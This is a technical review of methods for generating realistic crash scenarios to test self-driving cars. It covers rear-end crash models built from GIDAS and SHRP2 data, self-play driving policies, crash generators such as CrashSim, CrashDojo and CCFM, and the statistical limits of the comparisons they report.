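### One investigated crash replayed hundreds of times

Bärgman and colleagues began with 103 rear-end crashes from GIDAS, the German accident database. Investigators had reconstructed the last five seconds before each impact. The team kept the leading car's movement and removed any evasive action by the following driver, so that the following car continued at constant speed. They then gave the following car a simulated driver.

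The glances came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 people in their own cars. The team used 4,604 glances off the road during everyday driving, the longest lasting 6.7 seconds. Drivers had their eyes on the road about 80% of the time. The distribution of maximum braking came from 45 rear-end crashes in the same study.

The team sorted the glances into 67 lengths and the braking into six levels, which gives 402 combinations for each crash and 41,406 for the whole set. They calculated each combination's probability by multiplying the probability of the glance by that of the braking level, since earlier work had found no relationship between the two. The simulations produced 9,951 distinct crashes. The team then added crashes in which the driver never responded, and weighted them to make up 10% of the total, because published estimates of the share of rear-end crashes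 caused by sleepiness range from 6.6% to 20%.

Some original crashes produced far more simulated crashes than others. If one produced 10 and another 100, counting them all the same would give the second ten times the influence, although each original happened only once. The team therefore weighted the simulated crashes so that each original counted about equally.

The simulations that Bärgman and colleagues call counterfactual replace the original driver's glance and braking with random draws. They show how the encounter could have ended with a different driver in the following car, so, like CounterScene's scenes, they are not strict counterfactuals. The leading car can follow its reconstructed path because its driver is mostly unaffected by the car behind. Fixing one car's path in this way would fail at a junction, where each driver responds to the other.

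### Generated crashes against the German ones

The 103 crashes took place around Dresden and Hanover between 2008 and 2022. All happened in daylight or at dusk or dawn, on roads with a speed limit above 50 km/h and without snow or ice. The team left out crashes at junctions or near slip roads, and those in which the driver behind steered to avoid the collision or meant to change lanes.

They compared real and generated crashes mainly by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. If two cars of equal mass collide with a speed difference of 42 km/h and stay together afterward, each has a delta-v of 21 km/h. Delta-v is a common measure of crash severity because the risk of injury rises with it.

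A direct comparison would have been unfair. GIDAS includes a crash only if somebody was hurt, while the simulation also produces minor bumps. The generated crashes had a mean delta-v of 13.6 km/h, against 17.8 km/h for the real ones. To correct for this, the team assumed that 70% of all rear-end crashes damage only property, estimated how severe those crashes are from a Swedish insurer's data, and fitted a curve for the probability that GIDAS would include a crash:

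$$P(\text{included}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.15 - 0.388\,\Delta v}}$$

A crash with a delta-v of 5 km/h has a 10% chance of inclusion, and one of 20 km/h has a 97% chance. The team applied this curve to the generated crashes before comparing them with GIDAS.

They also built a simpler model for comparison, in which the driver reacts to the leading car's brake lights after a random delay. The table shows both models after the correction. The injury figures are estimated from delta-v.

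| | Real crashes | Four-mechanism model | Brake-light model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delta-v | 17.8 km/h | 17.5 km/h | 22.6 km/h |
| Any injury | 37.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| At least moderate injury | 4.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| At least serious injury | 0.77% | 0.82% | 1.70% |

The four-mechanism model matched the real crashes very closely, while the brake-light model more than doubled the share of serious injuries. The brake-light model covered only 68 of the crashes, because in the other 35 the leading car was stationary or never braked.

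The agreement in the first row is less precise than it looks. When the team varied the assumed share of property-damage crashes from 55% to 85%, the model's mean delta-v moved by about 2.6 km/h, more than seven times the remaining difference from GIDAS. Raising the share of sleeping drivers from 10% to 13.5% would have eliminated that difference. The team had first used glances from 20 Volvo employees, none longer than 2.6 seconds, and these lowered the mean by 1.4 km/h. They switched to the American data after noticing how much the longest glances mattered, and the fit improved. They had good reasons to switch, since the employees knew they were in an experiment, but the match was therefore not a blind prediction.

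The advantage over the brake-light model is better supported. That model's mean severity was higher than that of real crashes even before the correction, which can only raise the mean because it removes minor crashes. Both models started from real crashes, so that starting point alone does not guarantee realistic severity.

A second test showed a mismatch that the averages had hidden. The team ranked each real crash by severity among the crashes generated from it. With a perfect model, the real crash would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. Too many real crashes fell towards the severe end, so the model tended to make individual crashes too mild. Selection could explain part of this, because GIDAS excludes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Under the brake-light model, by contrast, about 40% of the real crashes fell in the mildest fifth of their generated versions, and some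 were milder than all of them.

Reconstructions of real crashes are partly estimates. Investigators often have little evidence of the initial speeds or of when and how hard the drivers braked, so they fill the gaps with assumptions. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the reconstructions.

### Removing the long glances

Because the model includes glances, Bärgman and colleagues could intervene on them and simulate what would happen if nobody looked away for long, for instance because a system in the car alerted them. Removing all glances longer than three seconds prevented 37% of the crashes, and removing those longer than two seconds prevented 51%. With the two-second limit, 30 of the 103 original crashes no longer produced any simulated crash. The remaining crashes were also milder, with a mean delta-v of 10.1 km/h instead of 13.6 km/h.

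No real system could prevent every long glance, and the calculation also assumes that glances are independent of the traffic. The team points to a 2017 comparison suggesting that drivers in China, where gaps between cars are typically short, keep their eyes on the road more than drivers in the United States. If people also look away less when they are close to the car in front, the model combines long glances with short gaps too often. The gap would then confound the relationship between glances and crashes. To correct for this, the team recommends that future work measure glances separately for different gaps.

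A model like this could also improve the traffic around an ego vehicle. In the simulation that Schofield and colleagues described, the car behind hit the ego vehicle at a yellow light because the traffic model had not learned to react. A driver from the Chalmers model might also hit it, but only because of a glance, a short gap, weak braking or sleep, with probabilities that researchers have estimated from real drivers. Bärgman and colleagues note that the sleeping driver is hard to include in a continuous traffic simulation, rather than one lasting a few seconds.

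### Combining databases to cover every severity

All 103 crashes injured someone, so variations on them may not represent rear-end crashes in general. In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2025) set out to generate crashes from the lightest contact to the most severe, in the proportions found on American roads.

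No single database has what this requires. SHRP2 recorded both near-crashes and crashes, but very few of the crashes were severe. The US Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) includes severe crashes, but it covers only crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and the team could use its recorded speeds for only one of the two cars. GIDAS describes both cars, but it covers only German crashes in which someone was hurt, and the cars' movements are reconstructed. The team's combined data on both cars came mostly from Germany, and in 15% of cases the car behind started at exactly 50 km/h, probably because investigators assumed it was driving at the speed limit.

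The team first reduced each crash to twelve numbers. Six describe the leading car's speed as up to three straight lines, for example gentle braking, then hard braking, then a steady speed until the impact. The other six are the initial gap, the following car's initial speed, its hardest braking, the time gap its driver prefers, how long a glance continues past the urgency threshold, and when the driver begins an unexplained acceleration. The last number covers the 9.2% of weighted crashes in which both cars are standing still and the following car drives into the leading one.

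The simulated driver differs somewhat from the one in the earlier model. The driver brakes once enough evidence has built up that the leading car is getting closer, and some of this evidence builds up even while the driver looks away. The settings for this braking response came from only 13 recorded events.

To correct the bias towards severe crashes, Wu and colleagues used a reference set of 132 American crashes that earlier work had weighted to represent all severities. They drew samples from this set and, for each sample, divided one unit of weight among the most similar crashes in the biased data. A severe crash that resembled few of the samples therefore received little weight. Of the 524 crashes to which they applied the method, 200 received no weight. Weighting also changed how the variables related to each other in the combined data on both cars, raising the correlation between the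 cars' initial speeds from 0.53 to 0.78.

The team then fitted probability distributions to the weighted data, separately for six groups, such as crashes in which the leading car was already stationary. They drew 10,000 samples, matched them with leading-car movements, and simulated the combinations. They kept only simulations that ended in a crash within 0.2 seconds of the five-second mark, because the original data covered five seconds. This filter kept some combinations more often than others, so the team weighted the 5,000 remaining crashes again to restore the distributions they had started from.

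Two of the 61 statistical tests comparing the generated crashes with the reference data showed a significant difference. About three would be expected by chance, but these two had an identifiable cause. The generator produced too few crashes in which a stationary car moved off with little room ahead, and too few in which the leading car never braked. Its acceleration rule came from a model of ordinary car-following and could not reproduce aggressive starts.

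Most of these tests were easy to pass because the final weights were chosen to match the same distributions. Delta-v is a harder test because the final weighting did not target it directly. The generated and reference delta-vs did not differ significantly, although the reference contained more very mild crashes. Wu and colleagues suspect that the slow sampling of speed in the American recordings made some impacts look milder than they were. The generated crashes had delta-vs of up to 13.8 metres per second (50 km/h), while the most severe SHRP2 crash reached 7.4 metres per second.

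The weighting makes the glances in the generated crashes follow a distribution derived from normal driving. But long glances help cause crashes, so they should be more common in crashes than in normal driving. The dataset may therefore represent the speeds and severity of rear-end crashes well without showing how often distraction caused them.

### Whether the differences matter for a safety system

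Wu (2026), in the Chalmers doctoral thesis *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, proposes comparing two sets of crashes by asking whether their differences are too small to affect the assessment of a particular safety system. Passing a significance test doesn't show that the sets are alike, because the test can miss a large difference when the sample is small. With a large sample, even a trivial difference can be significant.

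For each quantity, such as the time-to-collision when the driver starts braking, the method divides the reference crashes into bins with equal shares. It then simulates the reference crashes again with the safety system installed and gives each bin a weight $w_i$ based on the outcome, for example the risk of injury that remains. If $P_i$ is the share of reference crashes in bin $i$ and $\Delta P_i$ is the amount by which the generated share differs, the two measures of disagreement are

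$$d_{\max} = \max_i \left|\frac{\Delta P_i}{P_i}\right| w_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i |\Delta P_i|\, w_i$$

In a demonstration with an automatic emergency braking system, Wu capped $d_{\max}$ at 0.10 and $d_{\text{sum}}$ at 0.05. A weight of 1 represented a 2% risk of at least moderate injury.

As an invented example, suppose there are five bins with 20% of the reference crashes in each, and a generator puts 17% in the most urgent bin and 23% in the next. If these bins have weights of 2 and 1, then $d_{\max}$ is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 and $d_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.03 × 2 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.09, so the generator fails on both. If it makes the same error between the two least urgent bins, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, $d_{\max}$ is 0.03 and $d_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.009, so it passes. The full method also requires the 95% range of uncertainty around each measure to stay within the limit.

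An earlier demonstration in the thesis shows that the two kinds of test can give opposite results. It compared 866 GIDAS crashes with a reference set of 5,000 on four quantities. The leading car's hardest braking differed significantly between the sets, yet it was the only quantity that passed the equivalence test. The leading car's delta-v showed no significant difference but failed the equivalence test. Wu chose the tolerances to show such disagreements, so the results are not a basis for judging GIDAS.

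The framework judges realism by the purpose of the test, unlike scores that weight each quantity the same way for every test. However, it does not compare a system's estimated benefit in generated crashes with its estimated benefit in real ones. It also checks one quantity at a time, so a generator could pass with the right speeds and gaps but the wrong combinations of them. The reference set in the demonstrations was itself synthetic, consisting of crashes that Wu and colleagues had generated.

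The estimated benefit of a safety system can depend considerably on the source of the crashes used to test it. According to Wu, scenarios derived mainly from everyday driving contain too many mild conflicts and make a system look too effective, while those from databases of severe crashes can exaggerate the risk that remains. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe examined in 2022 whether everyday driving data could replace crash data in assessing emergency braking. Wu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that crashes generated from everyday driving data can differ significantly from real ones. This counts against generators that learn only from driving logs, though it does not show that modeling human lapses is the only way to fix the problem.

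### Other crash types and causes nobody listed

Both Chalmers generators produce only rear-end crashes between two cars in one lane, in which neither driver steers. They can't generate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, or a driver swerving into the next lane to avoid a collision. Bärgman and colleagues write that each new type of crash would need its own study of causes, model of how drivers respond in an emergency, and correction for the minor crashes missing from the databases. Wu and colleagues left out lane changes and steering because they had no data on adjacent lanes or sideways movement.

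CrashSim, a more recent generator, covers more types of crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares its output with real crashes across sixteen types, including lane changes, turns at intersections and conflicts with oncoming traffic. CrashSim matched the real mix of types more closely than the competing methods did, and reproduced more accurately how risk, response timing and emergency braking develop before impact. The restriction to rear-end crashes therefore seems to be a limit of the Chalmers models and their data rather than the whole approach. But a generator can produce the right mix of crash types and still simulate the wrong causes for individual crashes.

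The same problem affects the four mechanisms. Either more long glances or more sleeping drivers would make the generated crashes more severe, so a good match on delta-v can't show how much each contributes in reality. The 10% share for sleepiness came from the literature, and the validation could not have distinguished it from 13.5%. A tester who uses the model to predict the effect of shorter glances needs these shares to be right.

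A model with mechanisms chosen in advance also can't reveal a cause that its designers left out. Bärgman and colleagues expect their four mechanisms to account for the vast majority of rear-end crashes on highways, but they describe another that will matter more as cars do more of the driving. In a 2018 experiment with driver assistance, about 30% of the participants hit an object in front of them while looking at the road, because they expected the car to avoid it.

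## Fourth view: better data and training suffice without a causal graph

Supporters of the fourth view think a generator can learn to respond correctly without a causal graph, just as a driver can brake at the right moment without being able to explain why. They blame the failures of log-trained models on the training rather than on the lack of a graph. These models learn only from actions that recorded drivers chose, almost all of them in ordinary traffic. Supporters think a model could learn the right responses if it trained instead on the consequences of its own actions, in enough varied traffic and with real crashes among its examples.

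Some models without a causal graph already react well. SMART was almost unaffected when Schofield and colleagues took away its control of the ego vehicle, and control dropout made another model more stable. Graphs can also introduce errors, for example when CCDiff's 3-second rule deletes important arrows.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

In self-play, copies of one driving policy control every road user in a simulation, and the policy learns by trial and error. This avoids the confounding in the earlier pedestrian example. The policy starts out acting almost at random, so its pedestrians walk out in front of drivers whether or not they are yielding, and the policy learns from whether a collision follows.

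However, a reward for arriving safely permits many ways of driving. Traffic would be safe if everyone kept to the wrong side of the road, but it would not represent human traffic well. An earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced this tuning with a small amount of recorded driving. Their policy earns +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Road layouts, starting positions and destinations come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Before self-play, the team trained a second model, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. They then froze the anchor and penalised the policy for departing from it. Training minimises

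$$L_{\text{RL}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(h(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $o$ is what a road user observes, $h$ is the anchor, $\pi$ is the policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every action the same probability. Suppose the anchor gives braking a probability of 0.8 and holding speed 0.2. A policy that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19, and one that brakes with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 1.36. Training computes the penalty in the situations the policy gets itself into, including many that no recorded driver met.

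The policy trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The team tested it on 10,000 held-out scenes, once with the surrounding traffic replayed from the log and once with the policy controlling every agent. They compared it with a version of SMART trained on the full dataset and then fine-tuned in closed loop, meaning it was trained further on its own output to keep it close to the recordings.

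| Model | Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, model controls everyone | Realism meta-metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| SMART, fine-tuned | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

Anchoring the self-play policy to half an hour of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds. SMART had the highest realism score but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy. However, the self-play policies received every road user's recorded destination, which a generator normally lacks. Anchoring also increased the share of replayed scenes in which the policy left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

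Another experiment supports the claim that policies learn something from reactive partners that they can't learn from logged traffic. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic, which never reacts, caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes where they controlled every agent.

The remaining structure is the reward and the anchor, which both favour safe driving. The simulated drivers never look at a phone, and the half hour of ordinary driving that the anchor imitates contains almost no crashes. Such a policy is therefore better suited to simulating the traffic around the ego vehicle than the driver who causes the crash. Cornelisse and colleagues used replayed traffic and a simple safe-gap rule in place of people, so they did not measure whether the policy responds to a changed event as a person would. In the 200 most difficult scenes,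 the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

A tester who wants more reckless drivers could change the reward, but Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* that this usually means retraining the policy. Their generator learns from logs how strongly each driver appears to favour safety, speed, smooth acceleration and staying on the road, and a tester can then adjust these preferences. Their analysis predicts that speed is easy to control this way and collisions are harder, because collisions are too rare in logs to reveal much about a driver's preferences.

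### Traffic that crashes as often as real traffic

A developer can try to make simulated traffic crash as often as real traffic and in similar ways, instead of rewarding safe driving. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for one roundabout with a simulator called NeuralNDE. Its traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a real rate of 1.21. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

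Few realism tests examine crashes this directly. But a model can still get the crash total right if its errors cancel out, such as too many drivers who fail to give way and too few who brake late. Comparing crash types rules out some of these errors, but a model could still produce the right types of crashes from the wrong causes.

Some of the same researchers test self-driving vehicles with a newer simulator of this kind in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They fit the probabilities of human error to the observed frequencies of crash types, so the simulator's agreement with those frequencies comes from the fitting and is not a prediction.

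Because crashes are rare even in simulation, Liu and colleagues make dangerous manoeuvres more common and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[P(\text{crash}\mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a situation $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters in natural traffic and once in 10 in the test, each test crash that follows such a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction assumes that $p$ is correct. If the simulated drivers respond wrongly to the vehicle under test, the estimated crash rate will be wrong however many simulations the tester runs.

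*RADE* (2025) describes a diffusion model with an adjustable level of risk. In one experiment, the average crash rate rose from 7.3% at the lowest setting to 88.9% at the highest. Traffic volume also rose with the setting, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual amount, so the drivers' behaviour accounts for only part of the increase.

### Turning ordinary scenes into near misses

The self-driving company Waabi aims for realistic near misses, not a realistic crash rate. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, begin with a variational autoencoder trained on ordinary and dangerous scenes together. It compresses each scene twice, once from the opening alone and once from the opening and everything that followed. For a scene that turned dangerous, call the resulting lists of numbers $Z_0$ and $Z_1$. A second network $v$ then learns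 how to move from one to the other:

$$\min_v \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (Z_1 - Z_0) - v(Z_t, t)\big\rVert^2\,dt, \qquad Z_t = tZ_1 + (1-t)Z_0$$

This technique is called flow matching. To generate a scene, the program compresses the opening of an ordinary scene into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers in the direction the network has learned, and decodes the result. If it stops halfway, the scene is less dangerous. The tester can also choose one of three levels of danger.

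The team found only about 500 dangerous scenes in Waabi's driving logs. They added about 10,000 simulated ones in which a script makes one vehicle cut in or brake hard, and about 10,000 ordinary recordings. They kept a fifth of the real dangerous scenes out of training and tested on those. A near miss is a scene in which the ego vehicle's time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 3 seconds.

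| Method | Near misses | Road users that collide | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, all data | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 |
| Autoencoder, dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 |
| Conditional Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 |

The new method produced the most near misses and few collisions. Its speed and acceleration distributions were closer to the real ones than STRIVE's, but its distribution of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was further away. Without the danger levels, near misses fell to 31.9%.

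Changing the training data also had a large effect. When the second network was trained only on simulated dangerous scenes, 39.5% of the generated scenes were near misses. Training it only on real ones produced 35.4%, and using 40% or 60% real scenes produced 58.3%. This is good evidence that better data help, although the test set contained only about 100 scenes. It is weaker evidence that a model can do without human knowledge, because people scripted the causes in the simulated scenes.

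The model itself selects the vehicle that endangers the ego vehicle, which Gong and colleagues consider an advantage. But the second network trains only on scenes that ended dangerously, and the model generates the ego vehicle's movement as well as that of the other road users. A lead car that brakes hard and a driver behind who reacts slowly may therefore appear together because both made the outcome dangerous. The team did not test what the other road users do when different software drives the ego vehicle.

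### CrashSim and the use of real crashes as templates

Reconstructed crashes are too few, and too uneven in format, to train a general generator. The team behind *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* therefore trained CrashSim's diffusion model on ordinary nuScenes traffic and consults real crashes only when it generates a scene. Its library consists of crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from the SHRP2 recordings. CrashSim builds a scene in four steps:

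1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, receives an overhead picture and a description of the traffic, together with statistics on crash types. It selects a vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre.
2. A search finds the library event that best matches the type of conflict, the circumstances and the last two seconds of motion.
3. The program takes the next six seconds of that event as twelve changes in distance and heading, and lays them out from the selected vehicle's current position.
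4. Guidance steers the diffusion model towards this path and towards the timing of the original event.

The timing has three parts: when the conflict becomes apparent ($t_{\text{risk}}$), when the driver starts emergency braking ($t_{\text{emg}}$) and when the vehicles touch ($t_{\text{col}}$). With stars for the original event, the main terms that the guidance minimises are

$$w_r(t_{\text{risk}}-t^*_{\text{risk}})^2 + w_m(t_{\text{emg}}-t^*_{\text{emg}})^2 + w_c(t_{\text{col}}-t^*_{\text{col}})^2$$

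CrashSim's library of real crashes addresses a weakness of CounterScene, whose guided vehicle keeps closing in when a real driver would brake. Emergency response took up 32% of the run-up to the collision in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's scenes, and 12% in its scenes without the library, so the library closed half of the gap. In scenes from two competing generators, one of them STRIVE, the threatening vehicle mostly kept accelerating.

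The comparison favours CrashSim somewhat, because the guidance works directly on the timings that the test measures and the real crashes in the test appear to come from the same SHRP2 reconstructions as the library. Removing GPT-4o increased the distance between the generated and real mix of crash types from 0.093 to 0.281, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the realism in the mix of crashes therefore comes from GPT-4o, which received the real statistics in its instructions.

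The team used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. The ego vehicle followed its recorded path while they generated the scenes. They then kept the scenes fixed and ran five driving programs in them. The programs differed far more than they had in ordinary nuScenes traffic, which is useful for a tester. But the threatening vehicle brakes when it does because a driver in another crash braked then. If the software under test gives way early, that vehicle may no longer need to brake, but it will brake anyway because its path is fixed. The team names more reactive traffic as future work.

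### CrashDojo and a manoeuvre that stays fixed

Several members of the CounterScene team have since built *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a generator that reacts to the ego vehicle while keeping the test the same. Before the simulation starts, a program chooses one vehicle, one manoeuvre and a timetable, drawing on the American classification of pre-crash scenarios. A cut-in, for example, requires a vehicle in an adjacent lane. Each candidate goes through seven checks, and a candidate that fails fewer checks always ranks higher, even if another vehicle is closer.

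For a cut-in, the vehicle should have moved sideways by

$$\Delta d\,(10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5)$$

where $\Delta d$ is the full sideways distance and $u$ is the share of the allotted time that has passed. In an invented example with 3 metres to cover in 4 seconds, the vehicle should have moved 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after two. A flow-matching model trained on ordinary traffic generates the path, and the program replans it every half second. If the ego vehicle brakes, the path changes but the timetable does not restart. This is close to an intervention, because the tester sets one manoeuvre from outside and can give the same manoeuvre to different driving programs.

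The team ran five driving programs on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and nuPlan. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one selected vehicle hit the ego vehicle. SAFE-SIM is an earlier diffusion model with collision guidance.

| Scenes and driving software | CrashDojo | SAFE-SIM | CCDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned | 34.5% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
| nuPlan, rule-based | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
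| nuScenes, learned | 20.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| nuScenes, rule-based | 7.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

CrashDojo was clearly ahead of SAFE-SIM in only one group, but its selected vehicle hit bystanders less often. In the first group, this happened in 10.5% of runs, compared with 20.0% for SAFE-SIM and 52.0% for CCDiff. CCDiff steers several vehicles at once, which gives it more chances to hit bystanders. The comparison used only one random seed per method.

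The component tests used three seeds on another 100 nuScenes scenes. Against a learned driving program, the full system, which chooses the other vehicle by crash type, hit the ego vehicle in 23.0% of runs. The rate fell to 7.7% with a randomly chosen vehicle and to 11.0% with the vehicle that had the shortest time-to-collision. Against a simple rule-based program, the corresponding rates were 14.7%, 12.3% and 13.3%, too close together to show a benefit from choosing by crash type.

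The vehicle that CrashDojo controls adapts to the ego vehicle, but not as a human driver would. The program increases the pressure towards a collision when the two vehicles are unlikely to meet and reduces it when they are about to. This adjustment alone can change the pressure about sevenfold. If the ego vehicle evades, the other vehicle pursues it harder, whereas a real driver would brake if they had noticed the danger and carry on if they hadn't. The program also receives the ego vehicle's planned path, which no driver could know. Vehicles that a method doesn't control replay the log and can't react.

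### Collisions as a requirement

*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the collision a condition that the generated path has to meet. The system picks a vehicle and one of four collision types (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on). The type determines where the vehicles should touch, at what angle and how hard. At every generation step, the system replaces the vehicle's planned actions with similar ones that satisfy these conditions.

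The strict conditions produced far more collisions than ordinary guidance. On nuScenes, the underlying flow-matching model generated collisions with the ego vehicle in 8.2% of scenes. Guidance raised this to 10.2%, and the strict conditions raised it to 46.4%, with 84.3% of the collisions being of the requested type. CCDiff's collision rate in the same test was only 4.0%, but its driving was closer to recorded traffic, with a distance of 0.49 compared with 0.78 for CCFM. On nuPlan, CCFM's collision rate was 83.1%.

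CCFM needs no causal graph because it works backwards from the crash. It takes the ego vehicle's planned path, specifies a crash, and solves for actions that lead to it. The later collision therefore determines the earlier movement, which is the reverse of what causal validity requires. The scenes may still be useful for testing if the ego vehicle can avoid the crash. With more capable driving software, the collision rate on nuScenes fell to 36.1%, so some of the crashes were avoidable, but Li and colleagues did not identify which.

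Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier system, CRAG, in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. Despite the title, their experiments used no recorded crashes. For motorways, they put together vehicles that had passed the same place at different times in highD, a set of German drone recordings. For intersections, they ran a prediction model until it produced collisions. CRAG learns to distinguish three types of crash, then adjusts a traffic model until it produces the requested type. On the motorway, it produced left sideswipes in 14.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for a simple alternative, but frontal impacts in only 0.6%, compared with 1.6%. The results show control over the type of contact, but not that people crash in this way.

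### Interventions without human reactions

Critics object that several patterns of driver response may fit the same recorded traffic equally well. In the pedestrian example, 89.5% of drivers braked in the log, but only 67.5% would brake if a tester made a pedestrian step out in front of every car. If pedestrians instead stepped out at random and every driver braked with probability 0.895, the log would contain the same numbers, but the tester would find that 89.5% brake. More data of the same kind could not show which of the two cases is real. Neither could a few hundred real crashes, because crash records leave out the encounters in which the driver braked in time.

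Supporters can reply that self-play supplies the interventions the recordings lack, because the simulator can put a pedestrian in front of any driver as often as necessary. But the policy controls how that driver responds. The collision penalty trains it to brake whenever it can, and the anchor pulls it towards the 89.5% in the log. Neither leads to 67.5%, which depends on how real drivers respond when a pedestrian steps out without first checking whether they will yield.

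## Do the causal components produce the gains?

CausalAF had a higher collision rate than every generator it was compared with, and CounterScene had the highest on nuScenes. Neither result shows that causal structure was responsible, because the systems differ in many other ways. For instance, CounterScene and CCDiff use different neural networks, different rules for choosing which vehicles to steer, and different methods of pushing those vehicles towards a collision. Developers may also have tuned some systems more carefully than others.

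Changing the guidance alone can affect results more than most of the reported leads of one method over another. Li and colleagues used no causal graph when they replaced CCFM's ordinary collision guidance with strict conditions, and the collision rate rose by 36 percentage points. By comparison, CounterScene's lead over CCDiff in long scenes was about 10 points.

The results also depend on how a team runs the test. CCDiff's collision rate was 46% in its own paper, which also counts crashes that don't involve the ego vehicle. It was 12.3% in the long scenes of Jing and colleagues and 4.0% in the 8-second scenes of Li and colleagues, where STRIVE reached 20.8% and SAFE-SIM 25.8%. In 20-second scenes, CCDiff's rate rose to 11.3%, but SAFE-SIM had more collisions (26.1%) and the same combined realism score. Both outside teams ran CCDiff with its causal parts in place, so their results can't show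 what those parts contribute.

An ablation comes closer to answering this question, because it removes or replaces one part of the model and keeps the rest. But removing a causal graph takes away information about which road users matter and also gives the model many more inputs. A model with fewer inputs is often easier to train, even if those inputs weren't chosen for causal reasons. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would compare the true graph with a wrong graph that has the same number of arrows. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from sparsity (the small number of arrows) rather than causal knowledge.

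### How large a difference has to be

CCDiff and CounterScene were each tested on 100 nuScenes scenes, so one percentage point is a single scene. If two versions of a generator have collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ scenes each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A difference smaller than this margin could easily be due to chance. The table applies the formula to the main comparisons.

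| Comparison | Collision rates | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff with and without its sparse encoder | 46%, 42% | 4 | ±14 |
| CCDiff's ranking and ranking by distance | 46%, 37% | 9 | ±14 |
| CCDiff's ranking and ranking by people | 46%, 31% | 15 | ±13 |
| CounterScene's choice of vehicle and a random choice | 11%, 10% | 1 | ±8 |
| CounterScene's choice and CCDiff's choice | 11%, 8% | 3 | ±8 |
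| CounterScene with and without timing compression, 10 seconds | 32%, 24% | 8 | ±12 |
| CounterScene and CCDiff as whole systems, 8–10 seconds | 22.7%, 12.3% | 10.4 | ±10.4 |

Only the comparison with human ranking is clearly outside its margin. CounterScene's overall lead over CCDiff is right at the edge.

The formula treats the two sets of scenes as independent, although each team ran all its versions on the same scenes. If the versions mostly crash in the same scenes, the true margin is smaller. Even then, a gap of five scenes or fewer in 100 is never enough by itself to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. If two equally good versions differ in only five scenes, all five will favour the same version one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. By the formula, a team would need about 760 scenes to bring the margin down to 5 points for collision rates near 45%.

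### CausalAF's masks

Ding and colleagues compared three versions of CausalAF with the same network and training settings. The first had no masks. The second had only the order mask, which puts causes before effects. The full version added the visibility mask, which hides everything but direct causes.

| Scene | No masks | Both masks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.35 | 0.83 |
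| Highway | 0.53 | 0.91 |

In the pedestrian scene, the order mask alone reached 0.57, so each mask seems to account for about half of the gain. These are the largest effects in any of the three papers, but the reported spreads are hard to interpret. The intersection result without masks is 0.29 ± 0.84. A rate with an average of 0.29 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.45, or 0.64 if there were only two runs, so the 0.84 must be something other than a standard deviation. If it reflects variation between training runs, the version without masks was very unreliable, and its average is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

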